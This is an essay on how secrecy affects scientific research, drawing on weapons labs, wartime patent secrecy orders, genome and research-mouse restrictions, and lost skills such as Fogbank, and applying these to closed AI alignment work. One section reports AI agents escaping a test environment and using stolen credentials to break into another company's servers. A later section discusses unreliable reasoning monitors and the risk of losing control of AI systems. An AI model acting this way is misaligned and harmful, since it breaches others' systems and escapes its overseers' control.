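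But cleared reviewers answer the questions their sponsors ask, and the sponsors can ignore the answers. Jerome Wiesner, who had been President Kennedy's science adviser, argued inside the government against building a missile defense. In The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors*, he says he gave up after the Johnson administration decided in 1967 to build a small system, because he saw the decision as political. He then opposed it in public, which he could do because the public already knew about the system. If a program's existence is secret, an adviser who loses the argument inside the government can't legally take it to the public.

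Like the NSA, Los Alamos has its own classified journal, *Weapons Review Letters*, and the correction to the lithium story came out of a project connected with it. *An academic approach* (Spivey, 2026) explains that the Los Alamos scientist Mark Chadwick invited colleagues to study the laboratory's early fusion research, and the journal published 35 papers. Fourteen also appeared in an open journal, including the paper that rejects the lithium story but apparently not the two with the detailed calculations. Outsiders therefore can't check the correction, because reading those two papers requires permission and a clearance.

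A journal can circulate a correction only after someone has decided to look for the error. Chadwick began his historical work, which Spivey calls a passion project, while working from home during the Covid pandemic. Ogle's request for an upper limit worked better because the test plan depended on the answer. To find errors, a secret program should probably assign someone to check for them.

### Does secrecy do more damage over time?

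The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz thought that secret organizations get worse at catching their own mistakes as they age. He wrote about the subject in *The Weapon of Openness*, an essay published by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with new technologies. Kantrowitz knew military research from the inside. He had worked out how missile warheads could re-enter the atmosphere without burning up, and had founded a laboratory that built some of the most powerful lasers of its time.

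Kantrowitz (1989) starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying out ideas and eliminating errors. He distinguishes "ordinary" errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. Correcting a cherished error means fighting those people. In open science, the fight takes place in journals and at meetings, where critics who don't depend on the project can join in. In a secret project, Kantrowitz argues, it almost inevitably becomes a political battle that the side with more political strength wins, although both sides keep using scientific language.

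The X-ray laser fits this description very well, since Woodruff had a better argument than Teller but weaker connections. The RBMK's control rods also fit. The lithium error doesn't, because it lasted longer than any of the others without anyone powerful defending it. Kantrowitz's scheme doesn't account for errors that persist through neglect, which may be common in programs where few people are allowed to check the work.

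Kantrowitz's claim about time depends on how people learn to abuse secrecy. An official uses it to hide a failure or outmaneuver a rival agency, colleagues see that this works and goes unpunished, and some copy him. The habit takes years to spread. A new organization, staffed in an emergency by people from open universities, still has their standards, so secrecy can serve it well for a short time. Kantrowitz explains the success of American science in the Second World War this way. He was convinced the results would have been quite different if the country had entered the war with an old and well-developed secrecy system.

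Kantrowitz also used the NSA's own objections against it. The agency had complained that a handful of mathematicians publishing openly might show other countries that their own codes were weak. He pointed out that, if so, the NSA must have believed those countries' secret experts would miss things that a small open group would find. He saw no reason to assume that America's secret experts were different.

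The main objection to Kantrowitz is that long-lived secret organizations show no clear decline. The NSA has worked in secret since 1952, and nobody has shown that it was worse at codebreaking in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Its lead over academics shrank, but mostly because there were so many more academics. Los Alamos was about 80 years old when it corrected the Bravo story. By Kantrowitz's account, the Manhattan Project should have been at its healthiest in its first years, but it had serious trouble then, including the near-disaster with uranium solution at Oak Ridge. Budgets, staff and missions also changed over the decades, so isolating the effect of age would be hard even with full access to the archives.

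Another, weaker objection is that private companies routinely develop products in secret without failing. Kantrowitz was worried about operations that face neither public scrutiny nor the market, whereas a company eventually finds out whether customers want its product. The market helps much less with safety problems that customers can't see.

Kantrowitz offers very little evidence for gradual decay, and admits that researchers like him start with a strong bias toward openness. The cases support a more modest version of his argument. The harm from secrecy seems fairly constant over time, but it is greatest when powerful people have already committed to a claim. That can happen in a new organization as easily as in an old one. A private alignment group whose founders have staked their reputations on one method would be at risk from the start.

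He wanted the government to fund small, cheap unclassified research programs alongside the secret ones, with no access to their secrets, so that the public would have independent information. Without it, he argued, a debate over a secret technology turns into a contest between authorities. In the 1960 presidential election, for example, John F. Kennedy's side claimed that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. It was not, but much of the evidence was secret, and *Security Classification of Information* suggests that classification may have affected the result.

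Kantrowitz had already tried something similar with missile defense. In May 1985 he brought four scientists, including Richard Garwin, a leading critic of Reagan's program, to Dartmouth College to question each other in public about the program's technical basis. According to Reason's *Mr. Nose Cone and the Weapon of Openness*, they agreed about far more than anyone had expected and narrowed their remaining disputes to specific questions. Kantrowitz called this a major contribution, though he was judging his own experiment, and politicians showed little interest. Still, the scientists made this progress in public, in the same year that Woodruff gave up his post.

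### How long open science keeps its errors

Open science can also be slow to correct mistakes. In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes. Biologists everywhere could check this with a microscope, but for more than thirty years they kept finding 48. One group in Sweden could find only 46 in liver cells and put the work aside. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, using a better way of spreading the chromosomes apart, published the correct count of 46.

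Publishing an answer doesn't guarantee that people will read it, either. Bethe explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1946 why a bomb could not ignite the air. But in 1959, after interviewing Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that the wartime scientists had put the danger at slightly less than three in a million. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* discusses the alarm that followed. Another scientist repeated the figure in the *Bulletin* in 1975, and Bethe had to rebut it again. Secrecy may have helped the rumor survive, since Teller's full report remained classified until 1979.

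When outsiders do care about a claim, they can check it quickly. In March 1989, two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Laboratories around the world tried to repeat the experiment, even though the chemists had released few details. By early May, physicists and chemists at Caltech and elsewhere had presented strong evidence against the claim. It had powerful supporters, including Utah's legislature, which had voted $5 million for the research. But the critics at Caltech did not work for the University of Utah and did not need its permission to speak.

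## What do measurements say about secrecy and research output?

Economists have tried to measure how secrecy affects thousands of inventions or scientists, usually by studying cases where a government or company suddenly restricted or released information. This is better evidence than the 1970 task force had when it judged, by looking at whole industries, that releasing wartime electronics research had helped the United States.

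The studies measure both a team's own output, which shows how much secrecy slows the team down (*c*), and follow-on research, which is later work that builds on a result, often by people the original team has never met. A weapons program wants outsiders to do as little follow-on research as possible, while an alignment group usually wants them to do more, because a safety method does more good if other developers improve it and use it. Economists know much more about follow-on research than about a secret team's own output, because outsiders' papers and patents are public.

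### The sealed patents of the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress allowed the US Patent Office to order inventors to keep their applications secret. By the end of the war the office had issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 applications, or roughly one in 25, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. An inventor who received an order could not get a patent, appeal, or tell anyone about the invention without permission. If he did tell someone, he could lose his patent rights and spend two years in prison. He could offer the invention to the government and hope for payment later.

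Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the archives of three wartime agencies to identify 8,475 of the sealed applications. To see whether anyone built on these inventions, he counted citations to them in later patents. Patent examiners added most citations in this period, so a citation shows that two inventions were closely related, but not that the later inventor had read the earlier patent.

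Officials had deliberately sealed the important inventions, so Gross could not just compare secret patents with open ones. Secret patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year, so that comparison would suggest that secrecy helps.

A better comparison is possible because the Patent Office lifted almost all the remaining secrecy orders at once, on 30 November 1945, except those on nuclear inventions and a few others. An application from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. If secrecy discourages follow-on work, the early secret patents should have led to less of it than the late ones, relative to open patents of the same type and age.

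| Filing year | Average extra wait for a secret patent | Secret patents' chance of ever receiving a citation, compared with patents that officials reviewed but did not seal |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.5 years | 6.5 points lower |
| 1941 | 2.3 years | 3.9 points lower |
| 1942 | 1.3 years | 1.7 points lower |
| 1943 | 0.8 years | 2.1 points higher |
| 1944 | 0.4 years | 0.4 points higher |
| 1945 | 0.2 years | 6.4 points higher |

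The last column covers only applicants without contracts from the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran most American war research outside the bomb project. In this group, secret patents' chance of being cited at least once rose by 12.9 percentage points relative to other patents between 1940 and 1945. Gross reports this as nearly 15 percent. The two figures are consistent, because 86 percent of the group's patents received at least one citation, and 12.9 is 15 percent of 86. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 22 points.

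Officials probably didn't become choosier about which inventions to seal. The share of reviewed applications that they sealed rose from about 25 percent in 1941 to 40 percent in 1945, which suggests that their standards stayed the same or loosened. If they had been sealing only the very best inventions by 1945, the pattern could have been misleading.

Long secrecy mainly affected whether a patent received one or two citations rather than none. Gross could not detect an effect on a patent's chance of receiving more. Later inventors may have built on the most influential inventions anyway, while modest ones lost the few citations they would have had.

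He found no detectable effect for companies and universities with war research contracts, and the effect disappears when everyone is in a single sample. Contractors could ask permission to describe a secret invention to military suppliers and other trusted people. They received it "sometimes — if not often", according to NBER's *WWII Policy Kept Patents Secret, Slowed Innovation* (2019). This controlled sharing may have prevented the damage, which would be good news for a closed alignment program with many cleared researchers. But the study can't separate the effect of sharing from the effects of having government money and a customer waiting for the work.

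### The missing generation

Secrecy that ended in 1945 could have reduced later citations in two ways. People might have forgotten the inventions for good, or they might only have been unable to build on them for a few years. Gross found that the shortfall in citations came from inventions filed three to four years after the secret one, and that it faded among later inventions. He interprets this as a lost generation of follow-on work, although inventors eventually returned to these subjects.

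Patents did not have to list citations until 1947, so he also tracked new technical words. New words from secret patents filed in 1940 spread less than those from open patents filed that year, but there was no such gap for patents filed in 1943 and 1944. This result supports the citation figures, though the secret patents contained fewer than a hundred new words.

The loss came from other people's work. Long secrecy had no detectable effect on how often owners cited their secret patents in their own later ones. This is the most direct evidence that secrecy can hold back other people's research without harming the owner's, but it isn't conclusive. Owners rarely cited themselves, so a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

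Secrecy orders also hurt many owners by removing the reward for inventing. A firm whose wartime patent applications in a field were all ordered secret was roughly 25 to 30 percentage points less likely to patent in that field after the war than a firm with hardly any ordered secret, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. It was largest among small firms and those without war contracts. Some of these firms may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets instead. Gross thinks many did cut back their research, because large firms, which would have found it easier to switch to trade secrets, changed their behavior less than small ones.

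Even Du Pont, the largest American chemical company, seems to have had trouble selling secret inventions. Gross searched its product catalogs for chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patents. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents were in the catalogs, but almost none of the terms from secret patents were in the 1944 or 1946 catalogs. By 1949 the difference had disappeared. A salaried alignment researcher does not depend on sales, so the effect on firms is a poor guide to what would happen inside a closed laboratory.

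The orders do seem to have kept the inventions out of public view. Gross explains in a summary of his work that words from secret patents, such as "radar", suddenly became more common in books and other patents in 1945. This does not show that foreign governments knew nothing of the inventions, since a spy who stole a radar design would not have published it.

The study also does not show whether American invention as a whole suffered. The fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly before and after the war. Inventors who could not build on a sealed patent may have worked on something else just as useful.

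### Genes and mice

Restrictions much milder than secrecy can also reduce follow-on research. In 1999 the company Celera began racing the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. It published a draft in 2001 and let anyone view its data. Academics could use the data freely for noncommercial research, but companies had to negotiate a license to develop products from it. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project also sequenced that gene, and by 2003 the project had sequenced all of Celera's genes.

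Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared 1,682 genes held by Celera with other genes sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for the others, and about 3 percent had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4 percent of the others. Part of the gap arose because the public project had targeted medically important genes first. After she adjusted for how much scientists had already written about each gene, Celera's restrictions still seemed to have reduced later research and products by about 20 to 30 percent.

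She checked this in two other ways. When she followed the same genes over time, publications rose in the first year after a gene became free and stayed higher. She also compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it became free. Scientists soon published on both groups at similar rates, but they still knew less about the genes released later. These results are consistent with scientists losing a year of research for each extra year of restriction and never making it up.

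Restrictions on commercial use also reduced scientific publications, which is odd because academics could use the data. Williams suggests that licensing negotiations were part of the problem. To get a license, a company might have to reveal its idea to Celera, and the two sides might disagree about what the idea was worth. A private alignment group that offers its methods to selected laboratories under contract could run into the same difficulty, even if it wants them to use the methods.

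Research mice provide a similar case. The chemical company DuPont held a patent on Cre-lox mice, which let scientists switch a gene on in particular types of cell, and it heavily restricted academics' use of them. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, negotiated easier access. Knock-out mice, another engineered kind, also had a patent, but its owner had never enforced it against academics, so nothing changed for their users.

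*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) used this difference to measure the agreement's effect, comparing how often scientists cited papers about the two kinds of mice before and after it. A companion paper, Aghion's *The Public and Private Sectors in the Process of Innovation* (2010), reports that the yearly amount of research by universities and other public institutions rose 47 percent after the agreement. Most of the increase came from papers on subjects that scientists had not previously studied with those mice. The estimate is based on only 28 original Cre-lox papers, so the exact percentage deserves less weight than the fact that research increased.

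The new research topics are the most interesting part of the result for alignment research, because a closed group can hire people to work on uses it has already thought of but can't easily hire for those it hasn't. The published version of *Of Mice and Academics* reports that freer access brought in new researchers and did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. Defenders of patents could reasonably have feared a reduction, since people may invent less if they can't control what they invent.

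Making documents easier to find may also help. Before the internet, inventors could read patents in designated libraries around the United States. Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger used the spread of these libraries to study whether inventors benefit from reading other people's patents. Gross cites their work among studies that found gains in measures such as local patenting. Some legal scholars doubt that patents teach inventors much, because lawyers write them to reveal as little as possible. That objection matters less for the wartime orders, which banned inventors from disclosing their work in any form.

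### Scientists cut off from other people's work

The studies of patents, genes and mice measure what outsiders lose. The First World War provides better evidence about a team's own output, because it suddenly cut scientists off from research they had been using. Before the war, the German chemistry journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication. By 1917 it took about 500 days. Allied scientists then boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues, banning them from most international conferences in the first years after the war. The boycott officially ended in 1926.

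*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) draws on the dates stamped on Harvard's journals and on lists of the world's university scientists and their papers. During World War I, the share of citations going to recent enemy research fell by about 85 percent. Scientists probably had not seen this research, rather than refusing to cite it out of spite, because they kept citing enemy research from before the war.

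A comparison of American biochemists and biologists tested whether this ignorance reduced scientists' output. The biochemists had relied heavily on the best German research, while the biologists had relied mostly on American research. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, but after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30 percent relative to the biologists'. Scientists who depended on enemy research also produced less work that later earned a Nobel Prize nomination.

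War could have hurt the biochemists in other ways, for instance if more of them had worked on poison gas or died in the fighting. But the results were similar when chemists were excluded, and a search of more than 6,500 obituaries found no sign that scientists who relied on foreign research died at a higher rate.

Access to the best work mattered most. Dependence on the most cited 1 percent of papers led to losses at least twice as large as dependence on the top 3 percent. This is a concern for a laboratory that plans to withhold only its few most important alignment results, because other researchers probably need those results most.

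However, the biochemists were isolated, not secretive. A closed group that can still read everyone else's papers keeps the input the biochemists lost. The 30 percent figure is therefore a better warning about what could happen if all the leading groups stopped publishing at once than about what could happen if one did.

### When Soviet mathematics opened

The best-known study of whether research output rises when isolation ends found a complicated result. For decades, the Soviet Union had opened its mathematicians' letters from abroad and required them to get special permission to publish abroad. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialize in different fields. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one.

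After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than a thousand of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, found that the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled, which shows how much Americans had been missing. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

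Many of the Soviet papers were already available in English before the Soviet Union collapsed. Citations to papers from before the collapse rose by about 40 percent relative to their earlier trend once Americans could talk to the people who understood them. In 1962 NASA announced that a satellite had discovered a radiation belt with an unexpected boundary. Soviet rockets had found it in 1959, and translated journals had already described it. So publishing alone may not be enough to spread an idea, and a closed group that later releases a large archive should not expect outsiders to absorb it quickly.

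Yet the American mathematicians who seemed to have the most to gain, those whose fields most closely matched Soviet ones, published less. Borjas and Doran estimated that a complete match reduced an American's output by about 2.2 papers between 1992 and 2008, or a third of the American average. University jobs and journal pages were limited, and Soviet émigrés took many of them. The émigrés' papers roughly made up for the lost American ones, and there was no sign that total output grew much.

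This is the strongest evidence here against the idea that opening a closed field speeds up research. It is weaker than it looks, because paper counts mostly measure who gets jobs and journal pages. A solution to a problem that had gone unsolved for 20 years counts as one paper, the same as a routine result it pushes out of the journal. Alignment researchers who favor openness should still take the point about jobs seriously, since new ideas do little good if nobody funds work on them.

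### A closed team and an open one on the same problem

Measuring how secrecy affects a team's own speed requires comparing it with an open team that does the same work with similar resources. The study of Soviet science cities had no such comparison, but the genome race came closer. The public project began in 1990 but started large-scale sequencing only in 1999, the same year its private competitor, Celera, began sequencing. Both published drafts in February 2001.

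On those dates, Celera's restrictions did not noticeably slow it down. But Celera had the advantage of being able to read the public project's work throughout the race. The public project's rules required its laboratories to post their sequences online within 24 hours, while Celera released most of its data only with its draft. Celera may also have sped up the public project, which moved its target for finishing from 2005 to 2003 after Celera announced its plans in 1998. Williams acknowledges that this could have brought later discoveries forward, and her estimate of the damage does not take it into account.

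Drug companies' payments to Celera show that even a short lead can be valuable. Some paid $5 million to $15 million a year for data they knew would be free by 2003, because they didn't want to wait.

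## Who works in secret, and what happens to their careers and skills?

A classified program can hire only people whom its government will clear, whereas Celera, the company in the genome race, could hire any scientist who wanted the job. People in classified programs also have to accept that almost nobody outside will hear about their work.

### Clearances and nationality

The United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. Noncitizens with rare skills can get limited access to particular information, but few do. Investigators look into an applicant's debts, drug use and foreign relatives, and a Top Secret clearance often takes more than half a year.

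A citizens-only rule would exclude an unusually large share of AI researchers. The best-known count of AI talent, the think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, covers researchers whose papers were accepted in 2022 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MacroPolo treats them as roughly the top fifth of the field. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. About 63 percent had therefore earned it outside the United States, though many of them may have become American citizens since. If a third have, the rule would still exclude about four in ten of the researchers at American institutions.

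The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

The Manhattan Project was less strict about citizenship. Enrico Fermi was still an Italian citizen when he started the first reactor in December 1942. Britain kept Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, émigrés from Austria and Germany, off its secret radar research, which left them time to work out how little uranium a bomb needed. Officials at first kept them off the committee studying their calculation.

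Citizenship was also a poor guide to loyalty. Klaus Fuchs was German by birth, but his fellow spy Ted Hall was a New Yorker. Excluding a foreigner can also help a rival. Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties. The American government kept him in the country for five years, then let him leave for China, where he led its missile program.

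A private alignment group can avoid this problem by hiring whomever it trusts. It would lose that freedom if a government took over the work or required clearances for it, as the NSA may do for cryptography research at AI companies.

### People who say no

Some scientists could get a clearance but don't want one. The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb. In the mid-1980s, more than half of the professors in America's top 20 physics departments pledged to refuse money from President Reagan's missile defense program. In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's work analyzing drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse.

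These people objected to weapons more than to secrecy, so an alignment project would probably lose fewer of them. In 1970, a Defense Science Board task force warned that secret laboratories were struggling to recruit the most brilliant scientists, but secrecy may not have been the main reason there either, because the Vietnam War had turned many academics against military work.

Secrecy itself deprives scientists of public credit. James Ellis died before GCHQ announced what he had invented. Younger scientists face a more practical problem, because someone who spends five years on work she can't show anyone has little to put in her next job application. This makes secret work harder to leave than to enter.

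### What the weapons laboratories offered

Able people joined anyway. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied the weapons scientists at Livermore in the late 1980s for his book *Nuclear Rites* (1996). He had no clearance, so he got to know them mostly outside the lab. They were not all hawks, and some had protested against the Vietnam War. Livermore offered them difficult physics and some of the fastest computers in the world. It also paid better than a university and spared them from teaching and applying for grants.

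A nuclear weapons designer's career revolved around tests. He had to compete for one of the few places in the schedule and defend his design against skeptical colleagues. The test in the Nevada desert then showed whether his prediction was right. Gusterson compares this to an initiation, because a successful test made a novice a full member of the community. The colleagues whose opinions mattered to a designer knew which tests were his, even if his family did not.

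Gusterson's later essay, *The Death of the Authors of Death* (2003), describes how a designer's reputation depended heavily on what colleagues said about him and did not extend outside the laboratory. The United States ended nuclear testing in 1992, so younger designers never got the testing experience on which older designers had built their reputations.

The historian Peter Westwick explains in *Secret Science* (2000) how American nuclear laboratories built a classified scientific community after the Second World War. They held classified conferences and circulated classified reports and journals so that cleared scientists could criticize each other's work and get credit for their own. The laboratories also did a lot of unclassified basic research, which helped them attract scientists and gave those scientists work they could publish openly.

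Frontier labs can offer much the same attractions and far more money. A private group of twenty can't offer the same recognition, because a researcher's only audience is the other nineteen members.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

Scientists who leave a secret laboratory take with them skills that its files don't contain. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, meaning what people know how to do but can't fully explain in writing. Harry Collins gave the classic example in a 1974 study of scientists trying to build a new kind of laser. The design had been published, but he found nobody who had made it work from published papers alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one.

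As with the translated Soviet mathematics papers, outsiders could not learn everything they needed from publications alone. Secrecy also prevents the visits and phone calls that could teach them the rest.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to bombs in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), based on interviews with designers at Los Alamos and Livermore. The designers simulated explosions with computer programs that simplified the physics, so they needed judgment to know when to trust the results. They developed that judgment over years of working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the last designers retired without training successors, the world would in an important sense have uninvented the bomb. A later generation could build one again, but it would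 have to rediscover much of what the designers had known.

Britain's bomb program gives them some support. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, yet Britain took almost six years to test a bomb after deciding to build one in January 1947, while Los Alamos had needed 27 months. But Britain also had less money and had to build its own reactors, so missing skills explain only part of the difference.

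MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that weapons designers also had a reason to stress how much they learned from tests, because many opposed a test ban. Since 1992 the American laboratories have maintained their warheads without testing any, apparently with success, though at a cost of billions of dollars a year.

### Fogbank

The clearest case of a secret program losing a skill involves Fogbank, a material in some American nuclear warheads. Its composition and purpose are still classified. Workers at Oak Ridge made it until 1989. In 2000 the government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles, and needed more Fogbank.

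The Government Accountability Office explained in a March 2009 report why Fogbank was hard to remake. The nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of how workers made it in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left. Officials had assumed they could make it again because they had made it before. The trouble delayed the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008, and cost an extra $69 million.

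Better records would not have solved the whole problem, because the original workers never knew about one thing their process depended on. According to an article in Los Alamos's *Nuclear Weapons Journal*, engineers revived the old process but kept getting poor batches. They eventually discovered that the finished material needed an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients. Modern suppliers cleaned that ingredient more thoroughly, which removed the impurity.

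Secrecy made the loss more likely by limiting how many people learned the process, but neglect mattered at least as much. Programs that are much less secret lose skills too. In 2013, NASA engineers took apart an F-1, the huge engine used on the Apollo moon rocket, and found that its builders had made many adjustments by hand without recording them.

An alignment method could also depend on a hidden ingredient, such as a feature of the training data that its inventors never noticed. If they publish the method, other developers will soon report that it fails on their models, and someone can look for the reason. A closed group might not discover the problem until it trains a new model, perhaps after the inventors have left.

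### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Frontier labs, though not classified programs, also punish people for mishandling secrets. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risks of AI systems, to investigate. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that these outside investigators had six days of access.

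On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that all three researchers had broken the rules more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes a company statement that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not published the details.

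Korbak, Wang and Balesni responded with a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny leaking to the press and believe they never dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and did not put the reason in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

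Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable. He says that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups. OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

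Nobody outside can tell who is right, because OpenAI has the records and the three have their reputations to defend. The three may also have no legal protection, even if their account is true. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the legal research group LawAI, as saying California protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to their own company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. Bullock thinks this distinction is probably right.

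The three also write that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Their only evidence is what they have heard since leaving, but the fear would be reasonable if, as they say, OpenAI was still making up the rules for outside investigators while Korbak was working with them. In 1943, scientists at Los Alamos and Chicago at least had a written agreement listing who could talk and about what. The letter asks OpenAI for similar clarity.

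OpenAI had fired researchers over alleged leaks before, in 2024. Woo and Palazzolo named them in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* as Pavel Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety. Aschenbrenner later said he had checked a planning document for sensitive material and then shared it with outside researchers for feedback. A few months after his dismissal, he argued in *Situational Awareness* that the labs needed much tighter security.

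### Why other researchers left

Several safety-minded researchers also resigned in 2026, mostly for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superhuman AI (Fortune, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). He quit two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (2026).

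David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned soon afterward. He blamed a culture that rushes from one launch to the next (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). Robinson thinks OpenAI's approach of fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

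Joe Benton's departure from Anthropic's safety team had more to do with secrecy. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he complains that the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies". He doubts that politicians will restrain AI development while they can't see it, and he joined METR to help change that. He was as worried about the race as Coxon, but he also thought he could do more good by checking the companies from outside.

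In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to follow. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. Bengio concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public. He also has jobs to fill at LawZero, the nonprofit he runs, which is trying to build safer AI and has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany.

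If many people took Bengio's advice, more safety researchers would be able to speak freely, but fewer would know what the companies were doing. An open company in the same race would probably have lost Coxon and Robinson too, and a few departures are weak evidence about recruitment as a whole. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for slower development, and most of them presumably stayed in their jobs. The resignations do show that people who leave a private company can explain why in public, while someone who left a classified program over a secret danger could go to prison for describing it.

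### Can AI systems replace the staff?

AI companies are trying to build systems that can do AI research, which could make it much easier to work in secret. An AI system has no nationality and no career that depends on publishing, and a company can run as many copies as its computers can handle. AI systems have already found a new attack on lattice cryptography, a field with few experts.

AI systems could also reduce the loss of tacit knowledge, since a company can record every experiment they run and every instruction they write. Such logs would have helped with the missing records on Fogbank but not with the impurity, because a log records what someone did and not why it worked. If the company's own researchers stopped doing experiments, they might lose the judgment they need to tell when a result is wrong. The weapons designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed learned when to distrust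 their computer programs by comparing the programs' predictions with real explosions.

Copies of one model are also likely to share its blind spots, so a thousand copies can't replace a thousand independent critics. In alignment research, the system doing the work may also be the one whose intentions are in doubt. Developers try to catch bad behavior by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but Korbak and colleagues warn that this is becoming less reliable. Until developers have a better method, a secret project will still have to find people who can check the work.

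Automation would weaken another safeguard, because a project with fewer researchers has fewer people who might object, resign or warn somebody. Benton fears that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public knowing, and the loss would be easier to hide if only a dozen people worked there.

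## What happened when alignment researchers kept their work private?

Joe Benton left Anthropic because outsiders could not see what the frontier labs were doing. Eight years earlier, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Berkeley nonprofit, had decided to share less of its research. MIRI is the best-documented case of voluntary secrecy in alignment research because its leaders explained their reasons at length and later admitted that the main project had largely failed.

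In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had seen to worries about publishing dangerous work.

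### MIRI's reasons

Much of the new research sought an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train modern AI. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a model's numbers in whatever direction reduces its errors, and it produces systems that work without anyone understanding how. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, and his colleagues hoped to build capable systems that people could understand and steer from the start. Soares called the broader goal "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

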